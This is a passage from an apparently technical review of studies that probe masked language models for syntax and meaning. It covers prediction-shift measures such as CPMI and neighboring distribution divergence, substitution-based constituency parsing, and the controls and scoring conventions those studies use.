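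Jian and Reddy's experiment concerns attention, so it doesn't directly support conclusions about predictions. But conditional mutual information uses a similar principle, since it replaces both words many times and keeps only what the pairs have in common, though it leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged and doesn't require the new words to be of the same kind. Averaging conditional pointwise mutual information (CPMI) over Jian and Reddy's replacement sentences would show whether these differences matter.

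### A language with known dependencies

All of these tests compare a model with linguists' annotations, so when the two disagree, either may be wrong. An artificial language avoids this problem because its designers know every dependency in it. In *Neural Language Models Learn the Contextual Distributions of Dependency Structures*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained small BERT-style models on such a language.

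Each sentence has seven tokens. Many contain one of two three-token patterns, BAA or ABA, where A and B each stand for any of 20 tokens. A sentence with BAA also contains one of 20 M tokens, and a sentence with ABA contains one of 20 N tokens. The remaining positions hold random noise tokens, U. A typical sentence is "M U B A A U U". Both patterns consist of two As and a B, so a model has to recognize the pattern to learn the difference between M and N, and can't just count which tokens they occur with. Wang and colleagues added sentences without either pattern so that M and N were statistically independent of each other.

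The models were tested on new sentences such as "M U ___ B A ___ U". The M indicates that the pattern is BAA, so the second gap should contain an A. If the M is replaced with an N, the A belongs in the first gap. Without the M or N, there would be little reason to prefer one gap over the other. By the end of training, the total probability of the A tokens at the correct gap was close to 1, on average across 100 models. Results were similar across three model sizes.

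As a further check, they trained a model on a language in which every BAA became ABA, so that nothing distinguished M from N. It never learned to separate the two, even with 15 times as much training. The main model separated A from B in its vectors after about 4,000 steps, and M from N after about 39,000. In general, the models learned the patterns earlier than the tokens that go with them, but began learning both at around the same time.

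The language also shows a limit of pairwise measures such as CPMI. In "M U B A A U U", the M depends on the BAA pattern. But hiding any one token of the pattern wouldn't change an ideal model's prediction at M, because the other two would still identify the pattern. The model would give each M token a probability of 1 in 20 either way. The CPMI between M and each token in the pattern would therefore be zero, even though the dependency is perfect and the model has learned it.

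The lack of a shift here is due to redundancy, as with "two" and "dogs" in "the two dogs were barking". It isn't due to certainty, since the uncertainty at M is ln 20, or about 3 nats. Wang and colleagues detected the dependency by leaving two gaps, which made the pattern ambiguous, and then using a third token to resolve it. They point out that natural language is much less tidy, and their study covers only one level of structure. But if real sentences contain dependencies of this kind, no tree built from pairs of words will show them.

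### Shifts and reading times

Human readers provide another standard that doesn't depend on annotated trees. Kajikawa and colleagues estimate memory load by summing how much each earlier word shifts BERT's predictions for the rest of the sentence. Their measure correlated moderately with a count based on grammar.

They also compared 30 pairs of sentences like "The actor who called the doctor praised the reporter" and "The actor who the doctor called praised the reporter". The second type takes longer to read. Its total load was 171 bits on average, compared with 132 for the first. The sentences in each pair contain the same words, so the difference must come from word order. PMI between words ignores order, so it could not explain the difference.

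Kajikawa and colleagues then tested whether the load predicts how long people spend on each word. They used two collections of English texts and five measures of reading time. In one collection, 181 people revealed the text a word at a time, and 95 others chose each next word from two options. In the other, a camera tracked the eyes of 180 readers, giving three more measures. The researchers first predicted reading times from each word's position, length and frequency, and from how unlikely it was according to GPT-2. They then added the load to see whether the predictions improved.

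Adding the load improved predictions of reading time for all five measures, whether or not the model already included the grammatical count. Adding the count improved them for two measures without the load and for three with it. Each helped about as much with the other present as without it, so they seem to explain different parts of reading time. This fits the parsing results, where mutual information and grammar only partly overlap.

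It is less clear that the load measures memory. A higher load should slow readers down, and it did for four of the five measures. The exception was the time from first reaching a word until moving past it, which was shorter when the load was higher. Kajikawa and colleagues suggest that readers hurry on to resolve their uncertainty and come back later. RoBERTa gave similar results to the smaller BERT, but with the larger BERT, a higher load mostly went with faster reading. A higher grammatical count went with faster reading on all five measures.

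The sums may also be wrong, because BERT predicts each masked position separately. Suppose that a later phrase is equally likely to be "New York" or "Hong Kong", and an earlier word shows that it is "New York". The word provides one bit of information, but the prediction at each of the two positions shifts by one bit, so the method counts two. It can also miss information when a word changes which combinations are possible but not the probabilities at any single position. Kajikawa and colleagues propose measuring the information that everything read so far provides about the rest of the sentence, instead of adding up the contributions of single words. This would avoid treating the masked words as independent, but it would require the probability of each possible continuation without any context, which is also hard to estimate.

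## Neighboring distribution divergence and the meaning of edits, 2021–2023

Perturbed masking and CPMI both measure how much one word affects the prediction of another. In *A Novel Metric for Evaluating Semantics Preservation*, Peng, Li and Zhao (2021) instead measured how much an edit affects the predictions for all the words it leaves unchanged. They named the total effect "neighboring distribution divergence" (NDD) and treated a large value as a sign that the edit had changed the sentence's meaning. Peng and colleagues published a revised version of the paper in 2023 as *Contextualized Semantic Distance between Highly Overlapped Texts*.

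They also used NDD to decide which words to delete from a sentence, and argued from the results that it is sensitive to syntax and semantic roles. NDD does pick up differences that some other measures miss, but the argument about syntax and meaning is weaker because the experiments leave out several controls.

### Comparing the words that two sentences share

A common way to compare two sentences is to represent each as a vector and calculate the cosine of the angle between the vectors. If the sentences share most of their words, the cosine is usually close to 1, whatever the remaining words mean. *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (2024) found the same problem in English and Portuguese, where cosine similarity rose with the number of shared words.

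NDD avoids this by masking each shared word, as in the "heavy" example. If the word stayed visible, its two vectors would be similar mainly because it is the same word, which would hide the difference between the contexts. Peng and colleagues also use the sentence "The man sits beside the bank of the river". With "bank" masked, the model's candidates include "source" and "surface". Changing "river" to "town" makes "center" and "college" more likely, because the sentence is no longer about water.

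The procedure has four steps:

1. Find the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of words that occur in both sentences in the same order. For "I prefer the morning flight through Denver" and "I prefer the evening flight to Denver", it is "I prefer the flight Denver".
2. Mask one of these words in each sentence and record the two predicted distributions.
3. Calculate the distance between the distributions.
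4. Do the same for every other shared word, and add up the distances, giving more weight to words near the edit.

If q_k is the prediction for shared word k in the original sentence and q′_k is the prediction in the edited one, the score is:

NDD = Σ_k a_k · D(q′_k, q_k), with a_k = μ^(distance from word k to the edit)

With μ = 0.9, a word next to the edit has a weight of 0.9, and one ten words away has a weight of 0.35. D is the KL divergence, except in the similarity tests, which use the Hellinger distance and weight all the words equally.

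Comparing two sentences takes two runs of the model for each shared word. Searching for words to delete takes many more. Deleting each word of a 24-word sentence in turn takes 576 runs, 24 for the original and 23 for each shortened version. Trying every span of up to nine words in a 28-word sentence takes about 5,000. A faster version measures the shift only at the words on either side of the deletion, which brings that total below 450.

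### Changes of meaning and changes of grammar

Peng and colleagues illustrate the measure with edits to "I am walking in the cold rain."

| Edited sentence | NDD | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| I am running in the cold rain. | 0.66 | 0.990 |
| I am walking in the cool rain. | 0.81 | 0.995 |
| I am walking in the heavy rain. | 1.82 | 0.994 |
| I am walking in the hot rain. | 3.17 | 0.995 |
| I am swimming in the cold rain. | 3.29 | 0.986 |
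| I was walking in the cold rain. | 4.72 | 0.980 |
| He is walking in the cold rain. | 7.22 | 0.980 |
| He am walking in the cold rain. | 13.04 | 0.991 |

Cosine similarity gives "cool" and "hot" the same score, while NDD is almost four times as high for "hot". The first five rows are in a sensible order, but the last three are harder to reconcile with the idea that NDD measures a change in meaning. Most people would say that putting the sentence in the past tense changes its meaning less than making the rain hot, but the past tense has a higher NDD, and the ungrammatical "He am" has the highest.

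Grammatical agreement and the KL divergence probably explain much of this. In the original sentence, "am" makes it almost certain that the first word is "I". Suppose the model gives "I", "he" and "she" probabilities of 0.999, 0.0005 and 0.0005 before the edit, and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 after "am" becomes "was". The KL divergence at that position is then about 2.8 nats, because "he" and "she" were nearly impossible before the edit. The Hellinger distance is 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score for "He is walking" needs another explanation, since the two sentences share neither "I" nor "am".

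Peng and colleagues regard this sensitivity to grammar as an advantage because it helps an editing program avoid mistakes. But it also means a high NDD alone doesn't show that the meaning has changed.

A low NDD doesn't guarantee that the meaning is the same, either. In one of the NDD paper's examples of shortened text, a Chinese sentence saying that the country "plans to release" crude oil from its reserves becomes one saying that the country releases it. Removing the verb "plans" hardly changes the predictions for the other words, but it turns an intention into a fact. Negation could cause similar errors, since *A Primer in BERTology* reports that BERT handles it poorly. If the model's predictions are much the same with and without "not", a program guided by NDD could remove the word and reverse the meaning.

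### Similarity tests

For a larger test, Peng and colleagues used the Semantic Textual Similarity Benchmark, in which people rated the similarity of sentence pairs from 0 to 5. They compared RoBERTa's NDD with cosine similarity and with the change in perplexity, a score that rises when a model assigns lower probability to the words of a sentence. *Semantics-Preserved Distortion for Personal Privacy Protection in Information Management* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2022) reports the same results and describes the set-up.

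In four of the five tests, the researchers made the pairs by replacing words. For example, they replaced 20% of the words in a sentence with synonyms to make a similar pair, or with antonyms to make a dissimilar one. The fifth test used the original pairs and the human ratings. The table gives correlations multiplied by 100.

| Test | NDD | Cosine similarity | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
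| Synonyms or antonyms | 19.1 | 7.8 | 5.3 |
| Same or different part of speech | 22.7 | 8.1 | 2.8 |
| Same or different verb form | 11.2 | 9.1 | 8.7 |
| Same or different root word | 17.8 | 0.0 | 7.9 |
| Human ratings | 24.0 | 20.8 | 11.2 |

NDD does best on every test, but all the correlations are low. With a correlation of 0.24, NDD accounts for about 6% of the variation in human ratings, compared with about 4% for cosine similarity. Its lead may also be partly due to chance. Even with all 1,379 pairs in the benchmark's test set, the standard error of each correlation would be nearly 3 points, about the same as the 3.2-point difference. The test used fewer pairs, because it included only those whose sentences shared at least 80% of the shorter one's words.

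This restriction makes the test harder for any measure, because people probably rate most such pairs as fairly similar, which leaves little variation to predict. It also favours NDD. Li and colleagues report that NDD improved as the pairs shared more words, while cosine similarity did better on pairs with fewer words in common. Combining the two raised the correlation with human ratings to 28.2, so they seem to measure partly different things.

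The synonym test is the best evidence about whether NDD detects changes in meaning, because replacing a word with its antonym usually leaves the sentence grammatical. NDD outperforms cosine similarity most on root words, followed by parts of speech. Replacing a noun with a verb normally makes a sentence ungrammatical, so the part-of-speech result may show only that grammatical errors change the model's predictions.

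Cosine similarity was also a weak baseline as used here. The researchers took each sentence's vector from the special marker at the start of the text, which is a poor summary of a sentence unless the model has further training. In *Sentence-BERT* (2019), BERT's vector for this marker had an average correlation of 29.2 with human ratings over several datasets, while the average of all BERT's output vectors reached 54.8. *Fast and Accurate Deep Bidirectional Language Representations for Unsupervised Learning* (2020) found a larger gap on the benchmark that Peng and colleagues used, with 17.2 for the marker and 54.2 for the average. Further training can greatly improve either kind of vector, according to *How Does Fine-tuning Affect the Geometry of Embedding Space* (2021). These results cover pairs with all degrees of overlap, so averaging might not do as well on nearly identical sentences,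 but it would have been a fairer comparison.

### Shortening sentences and replacing names

Peng and colleagues then used NDD to shorten news sentences. Their program tries deleting every span up to a maximum length and accepts deletions whose NDD is below a threshold. They scored the shortened sentences by F1, comparing the words kept with those in a reference summary.

Leaving the sentence unedited gives an F1 of 58.2, because it contains every word of the reference, and the references keep about 44% of the original words. NDD scored 61.2, only 3 points higher than the unedited sentence but about 10 points higher than an earlier method based on perplexity, which scored 50.9. Adding rules to protect the syntax raised NDD's score to 62.3, or 67.1 with the faster version.

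People who rated 100 of the shortened sentences without knowing which method had produced them saw a larger difference. On a scale from 0 to 5, they gave NDD 3.46 and the perplexity method 2.56 for preserving meaning. Their grammar ratings were much closer, at 3.87 and 3.69. This supports the claim that NDD preserves meaning better than perplexity does, although the raters judged the whole program, not NDD alone.

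News summaries seldom use words from late in a sentence, so the program gives less weight to shifts at later words, regardless of the model's predictions. This makes later words easier to delete. With the 2021 settings, a shift at the 20th word counts about one-seventh as much as the same shift at the first.

NDD also proved useful for hiding private information. Li and colleagues replaced names in training data, choosing the candidate with the lowest NDD out of eight. When a language model generated the candidates, a program trained on the altered text to recognize names had an F1 of 78.2, compared with 69.2 without NDD selection. When the candidates came from a list of real phrases, selection raised F1 only from 87.8 to 88.7. Training on the original text gave 89.0. Choosing a replacement with a low NDD evidently helps to keep a person's name from becoming a place or an ordinary noun. Choosing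 the candidate with the lowest perplexity might do this too, but Li and colleagues didn't test it.

### Deleting syntactic subtrees

Peng and colleagues tested whether NDD follows syntax by applying the deletion program to 2,416 *Wall Street Journal* sentences and comparing the deleted words with linguists' dependency trees. A subtree is a word together with everything that depends on it, directly or indirectly. In "I prefer the morning flight through Denver", "through Denver" is a subtree, but "morning flight" isn't, because "the" and "through Denver" also depend on "flight". Deleting a subtree usually leaves a grammatical sentence.

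The control was a program that deleted the same share of words at random. These figures are for deletions of up to five words under the stricter of two NDD thresholds.

| Measure | NDD | Random deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted single words that are subtrees | 90.3% | 55.3% |
| Deleted two-word spans that are subtrees | 81.3% | 30.6% |
| Longer deleted spans that are subtrees | 65.7% | 26.8% |
| Deleted words that are the root | 1.4% | 3.7% |
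| Deleted words one or two links below the root | 38.9% | 42.7% |
| Deleted words further down | 59.6% | 53.6% |

NDD selects subtrees far more often than chance would. When the researchers doubled the threshold, allowing deletions that caused larger shifts, the share of selected two-word spans that were subtrees fell from 81% to 70%. We would expect this drop if deleting a subtree tends to cause a smaller shift than deleting another span.

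The two programs delete words at nearly the same depth in the dependency tree. Peng and colleagues expected NDD to delete deeper words, which they assumed were less important, but depth is a poor guide to importance. A phrase like "on Sunday" may be easy to remove even though it depends directly on the main verb, and the subject of a subordinate clause may be essential despite being several links below it.

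The result for subtrees has a simpler explanation than knowledge of trees. Deleting "flight through" leaves "I prefer the morning Denver", and a masked language model's predictions change a lot when a sentence becomes this odd. A program that avoids making the sentence odd will therefore tend to delete subtrees. To do this, it may in many cases need only information about which words commonly occur next to each other.

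Peng and colleagues also tested deletions guided by perplexity, which should be sensitive to the same damage. Subtrees made up 57% of the two-word spans removed this way, 24 points below the figure for NDD. The gap suggests that NDD detects more than a loss of fluency. However, as the researchers point out, rare words strongly affect perplexity. Deleting one can make a sentence look more fluent whether or not the word is a subtree. The probability of the words on either side of the deletion would have been a better measure of local damage.

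The test also counts only what the program deleted, so it shows that most deletions with a low NDD are subtrees, but not that most subtrees have a low NDD. Subjects and objects are subtrees too, and removing them may change the other predictions considerably.

### Finding predicates

The second structural test looked at predicates, the words that describe an event or state and connect its participants. In "Mary sold the car", "sold" is the predicate, and "Mary" and "the car" are its arguments. Because a predicate is related to several other parts of a sentence, Peng and colleagues expected removing it to cause a larger total shift than removing other words.

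They deleted each word in turn and ranked the words by NDD. The score is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen predicate ranks above a randomly chosen non-predicate. Random ranking scores 50%. On *Wall Street Journal* sentences, NDD scored 77.0% in the published version and perplexity scored 56.8%. This table gives the results from the 2021 version, where NDD scored slightly lower on those sentences.

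| Sentences | NDD, deletion | NDD, masking | Perplexity, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, *Wall Street Journal* | 75.8 | 74.6 | 56.8 |
| English, other sources | 80.7 | 80.2 | 60.4 |
| Spanish | 77.0 | 76.3 | 54.5 |

Masking the word instead of deleting it lowers AUC by only about 1 point. Unlike in the subtree test, then, the damage that deletion does to a sentence can explain little of the result.

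Peng and colleagues also tried replacing each word with a fixed one, such as "a" or "that", and scored between 77 and 79. They chose replacement words that worked well. Combining the three kinds of edit raised AUC to 80.0 for the *Wall Street Journal*, 83.8 for the other English sentences and 83.0 for Spanish.

NDD led perplexity by about 20 points, but perplexity was close to chance. With masking, it scored 48.5 on the second English set and 50.4 on Spanish. Perplexity measures a sentence's fluency, so it can be expected to be bad at finding predicates, and NDD's lead over it is little evidence of how NDD finds them.

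### Four missing or incomplete controls

Peng and colleagues kept the part of speech constant in most of the "cold rain" examples but not in the structural tests. They controlled only partly for position, and they didn't control for word frequency or run the tests on an untrained model. Each of these gaps could account for some of the results.

Word class matters most for predicates, nearly all of which are verbs in the Spanish data. If all predicates were verbs, and 5% of the other words were also verbs, such as auxiliaries, a rule that ranked verbs first and otherwise guessed would have an AUC of 97.5. NDD's 77.0 could therefore come entirely from a tendency to give verbs higher scores, with no information about their arguments.

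In English, the annotators also marked many nouns as predicates, such as "destruction" in "the destruction of the city". Comparing these with other nouns would separate the two explanations. Word class could also explain part of the subtree result, since articles and adjectives rarely have dependents. Comparing the result with random deletions of the same mix of word classes would show how much.

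Frequent words like "the" and "of" are rarely predicates, and they are often easy to guess from the rest of the sentence. As the link between prediction shifts and mutual information implies, hiding a word the model could have predicted has little effect on average. Frequent words also have less influence in BERT. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) measured the length of the vectors that attention combines and found a correlation of 0.75 between this length and a word's rarity, but almost no correlation between attention weights and rarity. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) took more of the network into account and found an even stronger trend, though not in the smallest BERT models.

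Frequency alone could therefore explain why most predicates would rank above most function words. It is less likely to explain why verbs would rank above nouns, because nouns also tend to be rarer than function words. Comparing words of similar frequency, or adjusting for how well the model could predict the deleted word, would show how much of the ranking these factors leave unexplained.

An edit's position affects its NDD because NDD adds up shifts at nearby words. With μ = 0.9, the other words in a 24-word sentence have a total weight of 12.6 if the edit is in the middle, but only 8.2 if it is at either end. This alone could give a word in the middle a higher NDD, and English verbs are seldom the first or last word of a sentence. For shortening sentences, Peng and colleagues changed the weights so that the total was the same for every deletion. But they also gave less weight to later words,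 which favours deletions near the end. English sentences often end with removable phrases like "through Denver" or "on Sunday", so these weights could raise the share of subtrees in the pruning test if the test used them. Random spans with the same lengths and positions would be a better baseline than random words.

Running the same test on an untrained model, as Wu and colleagues did for perturbed masking, would show how much of a result comes from the network's design and the scoring procedure. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) explains why this control is needed. Its title refers to a brain-scanning study in which a faulty analysis seemed to find responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. Similarly, a probe of a BERT with random weights classified the sentiment of film reviews better than chance.

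NDD would probably pass this test easily, since a random network would treat "flight through" and "through Denver" differently only because of the particular words and their positions. The paper also suggests using partly trained models, which could be more informative. If a BERT that had learned word frequencies and common word pairs but little grammar did nearly as well at choosing subtrees, the case for syntax would be much weaker.

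*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) proposes that probing studies handle such problems by stating a simple baseline in advance and reporting how much the model's representations add to it. For predicates, the baseline could be a classifier given each word's class, frequency and position. The test would then measure how much adding the NDD improves the classifier's predictions.

### A deletion experiment with a stronger baseline

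Liu, Xiang and Ding (2024), in *Active Use of Latent Constituency Representation*, used a baseline of this kind in a study of people and chatbots. They told participants that John speaks unusually and would say "she had" instead of "She had an idea". Participants then guessed how John would say another sentence, such as "We put some orders together". The answer "We put together" removes "some orders", which is a constituent, while "We put some" removes "orders together", which is not.

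People and ChatGPT both removed constituents far more often than chance. In one set of English sentences, people did so 93% of the time and ChatGPT 87%. As a baseline, Liu and colleagues trained a small network that received information about each word and its position but had no previous training on whole sentences. Given one example, it did little better than chance. The published version, whose abstract appears in Language Log's *LLMs and tree-structuring* (2025), concludes that word properties and positions alone can't explain the results.

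The small network did improve with more examples, though. When the examples involved any kind of constituent, it needed only about 10 to match people and ChatGPT in English. In Chinese, it never reached the human level, even with 700. A high rate of constituent deletions in English can therefore come from fairly simple information about words and positions, so the 81% figure for subtrees is not enough to establish that the underlying model represents a tree. NDD may still work differently from the small network, since its program learns from no examples of deletion.

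Another difficulty, raised in a reader's comment on Language Log, is that a model could find constituents without representing how they fit inside one another, because constituents are usually coherent in meaning and their words often occur together. The same is true of the subtrees that NDD deletes. Comparing predicted parts of speech instead of predicted words is one way to reduce the role of meaning, and *Unsupervised Full Constituency Parsing with Neighboring Distribution Divergence* (2021) does this with a variant called POS-NDD.

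## Finding and labelling phrases by substitution, 2021–2023

Linguists often test whether a group of words is a phrase by replacing it with another phrase. In "I prefer the morning flight through Denver", "on Sunday" can replace "through Denver" without disturbing the rest of the sentence, but it can't replace "flight through". The test also helps identify a phrase's type, because phrases of the same type can usually replace each other.

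In *Unsupervised Full Constituency Parsing with Neighboring Distribution Divergence*, Peng, Li and Zhao (2021) built a parser around this test. It replaces parts of a sentence with phrases of a known type, and treats a small shift in BERT's predictions for the other words as a sign that the two match. Unlike perturbed masking's parser, it also labels the phrases it finds.

### Comparing parts of speech

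Ordinary NDD would reject many good swaps because it is sensitive to meaning as well as grammar. Peng and colleagues therefore group BERT's vocabulary by part of speech and add up the predicted probabilities within each group before comparing them. If P is the prediction at an unedited word before the swap, the probability of a part of speech c is:

P_c = Σ_(w in c) P(w)

The prediction after the swap, Q, gives Q_c in the same way. The shift at that word is Σ_c Q_c ln(Q_c / P_c), and POS-NDD is the average shift over all the unedited words.

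In the three-word example used earlier to compare distance measures, the prediction moved from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), a KL divergence of 0.220 nats. If the second and third words are both nouns and their probabilities are added together, the total is 0.4 both times and the divergence falls to zero. Grouping can never increase the KL divergence as long as each word belongs to only one group, so it is more useful to ask which shifts grouping reduces most.

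Peng and colleagues illustrate this with edits to "The spider built its nest in the cave."

| Edited sentence | What changes | NDD | POS-NDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| The spider made its nest in the cave. | Neither meaning nor structure | 2.67 | 0.69 |
| The spider caught the pests in the cave. | Meaning | 7.45 | 0.81 |
| The spider a wasted bridge in the cave. | Meaning and structure | 18.39 | 6.42 |

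NDD is 2.8 times as high for "caught the pests" as for "made", while POS-NDD is only 17% higher. With "a wasted bridge", the sentence has no verb, and POS-NDD is almost eight times its value for "caught the pests". This is the clearest example in this research of separating structure from meaning within one measure. However, it is based on only one sentence, and the ungrammatical version also changes the meaning.

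A test with names gave a similar result. Swapping the names of people, places and organizations produced a much lower average POS-NDD than swapping phrases. This is expected if POS-NDD ignores meaning, since names are all noun phrases. For example, "A meeting took place in Jack" is grammatical but makes no sense. NDD was generally better at telling the types of name apart.

### Molds

The parser compares phrases with template sentences, which Peng and colleagues call molds. Each mold has one phrase marked and labelled. The 25 molds cover 12 types of phrase. Most come from the first 50 sentences of a *Wall Street Journal* development set, and Peng and colleagues wrote a few simple ones.

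One mold for prepositional phrases begins "Just days after the 1987 crash, major brokerage firms rushed out ads", with the first six words marked. To test whether "through Denver" is a phrase of the same type, the program makes two swaps:

1. It puts "through Denver" into the mold, which gives "Through Denver, major brokerage firms rushed out ads", and calculates the POS-NDD.
2. It puts the mold's phrase into the original sentence, which gives "I prefer the morning flight just days after the 1987 crash", and calculates the POS-NDD again.

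The score is the sum of the two. Both new sentences are odd but grammatical, so the score should be low.

For each type of phrase, the parser follows four steps:

1. Select candidates with rules about the parts of speech of the first and last words and the words on either side. For example, a prepositional phrase must start with a preposition and end with a noun, pronoun or number.
2. Score each candidate with every mold of that type and keep the lowest score.
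3. Remove candidates that partly overlap with phrases already found.
4. Discard candidates that score above a threshold, and resolve overlaps among the rest.

The rules exclude many candidates before BERT makes any prediction, including "flight through" as a prepositional phrase. But in "I prefer the morning flight through Denver on Sunday", they allow "through Denver on Sunday", and both swaps still give grammatical sentences. If "on Sunday" describes the flight, these words are two separate phrases, which the substitution test can't detect.

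### Results by type of phrase

On the *Wall Street Journal* test set, the parser with looser thresholds reached an F1 of 61.8 when labels didn't count and 51.5 when they did. With stricter thresholds, it scored 59.3 without labels and 55.4 with them, its best labelled result (the paper's text gives 54.5).

The table shows results for five types of phrase. For the last two columns, Peng and colleagues gave the program the correct phrases in short sentences, and it only had to label them.

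| Phrase | Share of all phrases | Found, ignoring labels | F1 with labels | Labelling F1, molds only | Labelling F1, molds and parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun phrase | 42.1% | 66.2% | 66.4 | 87.4 | 95.0 |
| Verb phrase | 19.8% | 38.8% | 43.1 | 67.1 | 94.2 |
| Prepositional phrase | 12.4% | 63.8% | 58.0 | 54.2 | 90.5 |
| Adverb phrase | 2.7% | 79.8% | 56.6 | 59.2 | 89.3 |
| Adjective phrase | 2.0% | 51.2% | 19.7 | 40.8 | 52.9 |

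Verb phrases are difficult because they vary so much. "Is so smart" and "to enjoy their lunch" are both verb phrases, but neither can replace the other in a sentence, so a mold made from one won't match the other.

The last column adds the probability of each label given the parts of speech of the phrase's first and last words, which Peng and colleagues estimated from the development set. This raised the F1 for prepositional phrases from 54 to 91. They didn't test labelling with these probabilities alone, so it isn't clear how much the molds still contribute.

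Without the divergence score, the parser's F1 fell to 32.5, or 25.7 with labels, so the rules alone can't account for the results. But this version keeps every candidate the rules allow, including many that overlap, so a low score is unsurprising. A fairer control would keep the same number of candidates as the full parser but choose them at random or by perplexity.

### Is the parser unsupervised?

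Peng and colleagues describe their parser as unsupervised and training-free, but "few-shot" would be a better description, because the method relies on a small number of labelled examples. BERT's weights never change, so the parser is training-free, but each mold contains a phrase whose type is already known. The rules, which Peng and colleagues derived partly from statistics about phrases, require a part of speech for every word. Each of the 12 phrase types also has a threshold and a tolerance, in two versions, which makes 48 numbers to set. In the stricter version, a noun phrase can score up to 2.0, but a prepositional phrase only 0.2.

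Shi, Livescu and Gimpel (2020) showed in *On the Role of Supervision in Unsupervised Constituency Parsing* that even a few labelled examples can help a lot. They trained an ordinary supervised parser on 50 labelled sentences, tuned it on five more, and got an F1 of 55.5. Swapping phrases between the labelled sentences to create more training data raised this to 58.5, and training the parser on its own output raised it to 61.2. Four unsupervised parsers tuned on the same 55 sentences scored 51.1 at most.

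A supervised parser without BERT came within a point of the mold-based parser's best score of 61.8, using about as many labelled sentences. This makes the mold-based parser's result less impressive, if the two scores are comparable.

### Why right-branching scores 16.5 or 39.8

Always branching right requires no model, so it should get the same score on the same test sentences. Peng and colleagues give it 16.5, but it scored 39.8 in the perturbed masking results, mainly because of punctuation.

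The 16.5 matches a figure that Htut, Cho and Bowman reported in *Grammar Induction with Neural Language Models* (2018). *Unsupervised Latent Tree Induction with Deep Inside-Outside Recursive Autoencoders* (2019), which introduced the DIORA parser, gives the same score and describes the settings. Those settings keep punctuation, count the whole sentence as a constituent, and convert the linguists' trees so that every constituent has exactly two parts. The same paper reports 40.7 for right-branching on sentences of up to 40 words, with punctuation removed and the trees left unconverted. The 39.8 was also computed without punctuation, and it doesn't count the whole sentence as a constituent because every parser gets that one right.

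*An Imitation Learning Approach to Unsupervised Parsing* (2019) explains that punctuation matters so much because the final full stop belongs to the sentence as a whole, but a right-branching parse puts it inside the smallest constituent at the end. On another set of sentences, right-branching scored 58.5 without punctuation and 18.5 with it.

In the Denver sentence, for example, right-branching without a full stop gets four of the five constituents below the sentence level right, for an F1 of 80%. With a full stop, it proposes "Denver.", "through Denver.", "flight through Denver." and so on, which are all wrong because they include the full stop. If the whole sentence counts as a constituent and the correct tree has only two-part constituents, right-branching gets one of seven right, or 14%.

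Other parsers gain much less from removing punctuation, so scores with and without it can't be converted by adding or subtracting a fixed number of points. DIORA's best run scored 56.2 with punctuation. *Compound Probabilistic Context-Free Grammars for Grammar Induction* (2019) rescored that run's output without punctuation and got 58.9, a gain of under 3 points, compared with about 23 for right-branching. With punctuation included, a rule that attaches final punctuation to the whole sentence also raised DIORA's average from 48.9 to 55.7.

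*Unsupervised Recurrent Neural Network Grammars* (2019) surveyed about twenty papers and found almost no two with identical settings. Its own parser scored 40.7 with one set and 52.4 with DIORA's. Both conventions are still in use. *Unsupervised Parsing by Searching for Frequent Word Sequences* (2024) drops punctuation, while *Hierarchical Token Merging with Recursive Autoencoders for Unsupervised Grammar Induction* (2026) cites DIORA's 55.7 against a right-branching score of 16.5.

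In the table comparing their parser with earlier ones, Peng and colleagues list DIORA's score of 55.7, which includes punctuation, alongside the compound grammar's 55.2, which doesn't. The highest score for an earlier parser is SPINN's 59.6, but SPINN learned from parse trees, so it isn't unsupervised. *Do latent tree learning models identify meaningful structure in sentences?* (2017) shows that 59.6 was the best of five runs that averaged 53.4.

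Peng and colleagues don't state which settings they used for their own score of 61.8. When they scored DIORA's trees, they got 54.7, which is close to the published average with punctuation and suggests that they used similar settings. If so, their parser beats right-branching by 45 points, or by 22 if they removed punctuation. Either lead is substantial, but the claim to have beaten every earlier unsupervised parser is much less certain.

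### Contextual distortion

Two later methods also edit sentences in ways based on substitution, but neither compares predicted distributions.

| Method | What it edits | What it reads | Score | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Swaps a span with a labelled phrase, in both directions | Predicted distributions, grouped by part of speech | F1 of 61.8, or 55.4 with labels | 16.5 or 39.8 (right-branching) |
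| Li and Lu | Masks a span, masks its surroundings, or moves it | Hidden vectors | F1 of 49.0 | 39.8 (right-branching) |
| Jian and Reddy | Replaces single words with others of the same class | Attention weights | UUAS of 57.6 on short sentences | 53–54 (linking neighbours) |

Li and Lu use three edits based on tests for constituents. For "through Denver", they are:

- Substitution: replace the phrase with a single mask, and compare the vectors of the other words before and after.
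- Decontextualization: mask everything except the phrase, and compare the vectors of "through" and "Denver".
- Movement: move the phrase to the front of the sentence or to the end, add commas, and compare the vectors of all the words.

If H and H′ are the vectors of the T words being compared, before and after the edit, the distortion is:

d = ‖H − H′‖² / T

Distortion is the sum of the squared differences between the vectors, divided by the number of words. Constituents should have low distortion, because the words inside a phrase depend mostly on one another. Longer spans have lower distortion whether or not they are constituents, so Li and Lu scale each score by the scores of all spans of the same length in the sentence. They then find the tree with the lowest total. Distortion isn't a prediction shift, because the words being compared stay visible.

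Li and Lu's scores are easier to interpret than those of the mold-based parser because their main comparison uses the same test without punctuation for every method. Their method reached an F1 of 49.0 with the smaller BERT, over 9 points above right-branching, and between 46.7 and 48.8 with the other BERT and RoBERTa models they tried. They used labelled sentences to choose only one setting, the layer to read.

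Substitution contributed least to the result with the smaller BERT. Leaving it out lowered F1 from 49.0 to 47.2, while leaving out movement lowered it to 40.9, barely above the score for always branching right. The method found only 39% of verb phrases, almost the same as the mold-based parser, while right-branching found 72%. It did much better on noun phrases (65%) and prepositional phrases (74%), which are easier to move without changing the rest of the sentence.

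Li and Lu also tested a multilingual BERT on eight other languages. Their method averaged an F1 of 45.8, compared with 42.7 for the best earlier method of this kind, and scored higher in six of the eight languages. But the comparison has no branching baseline, so it is hard to tell how much of each score reflects what the model has learned.

In *Unsupervised Parsing via Constituency Tests* (2020), Cao, Kitaev and Klein used similar edits and trained a classifier to decide whether an edited sentence was still grammatical. Their parser scored 48.2 at first and 62.8 after further training on its own output. Without training a classifier, Li and Lu matched the first score but not the second.

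### Syntactic substitutability

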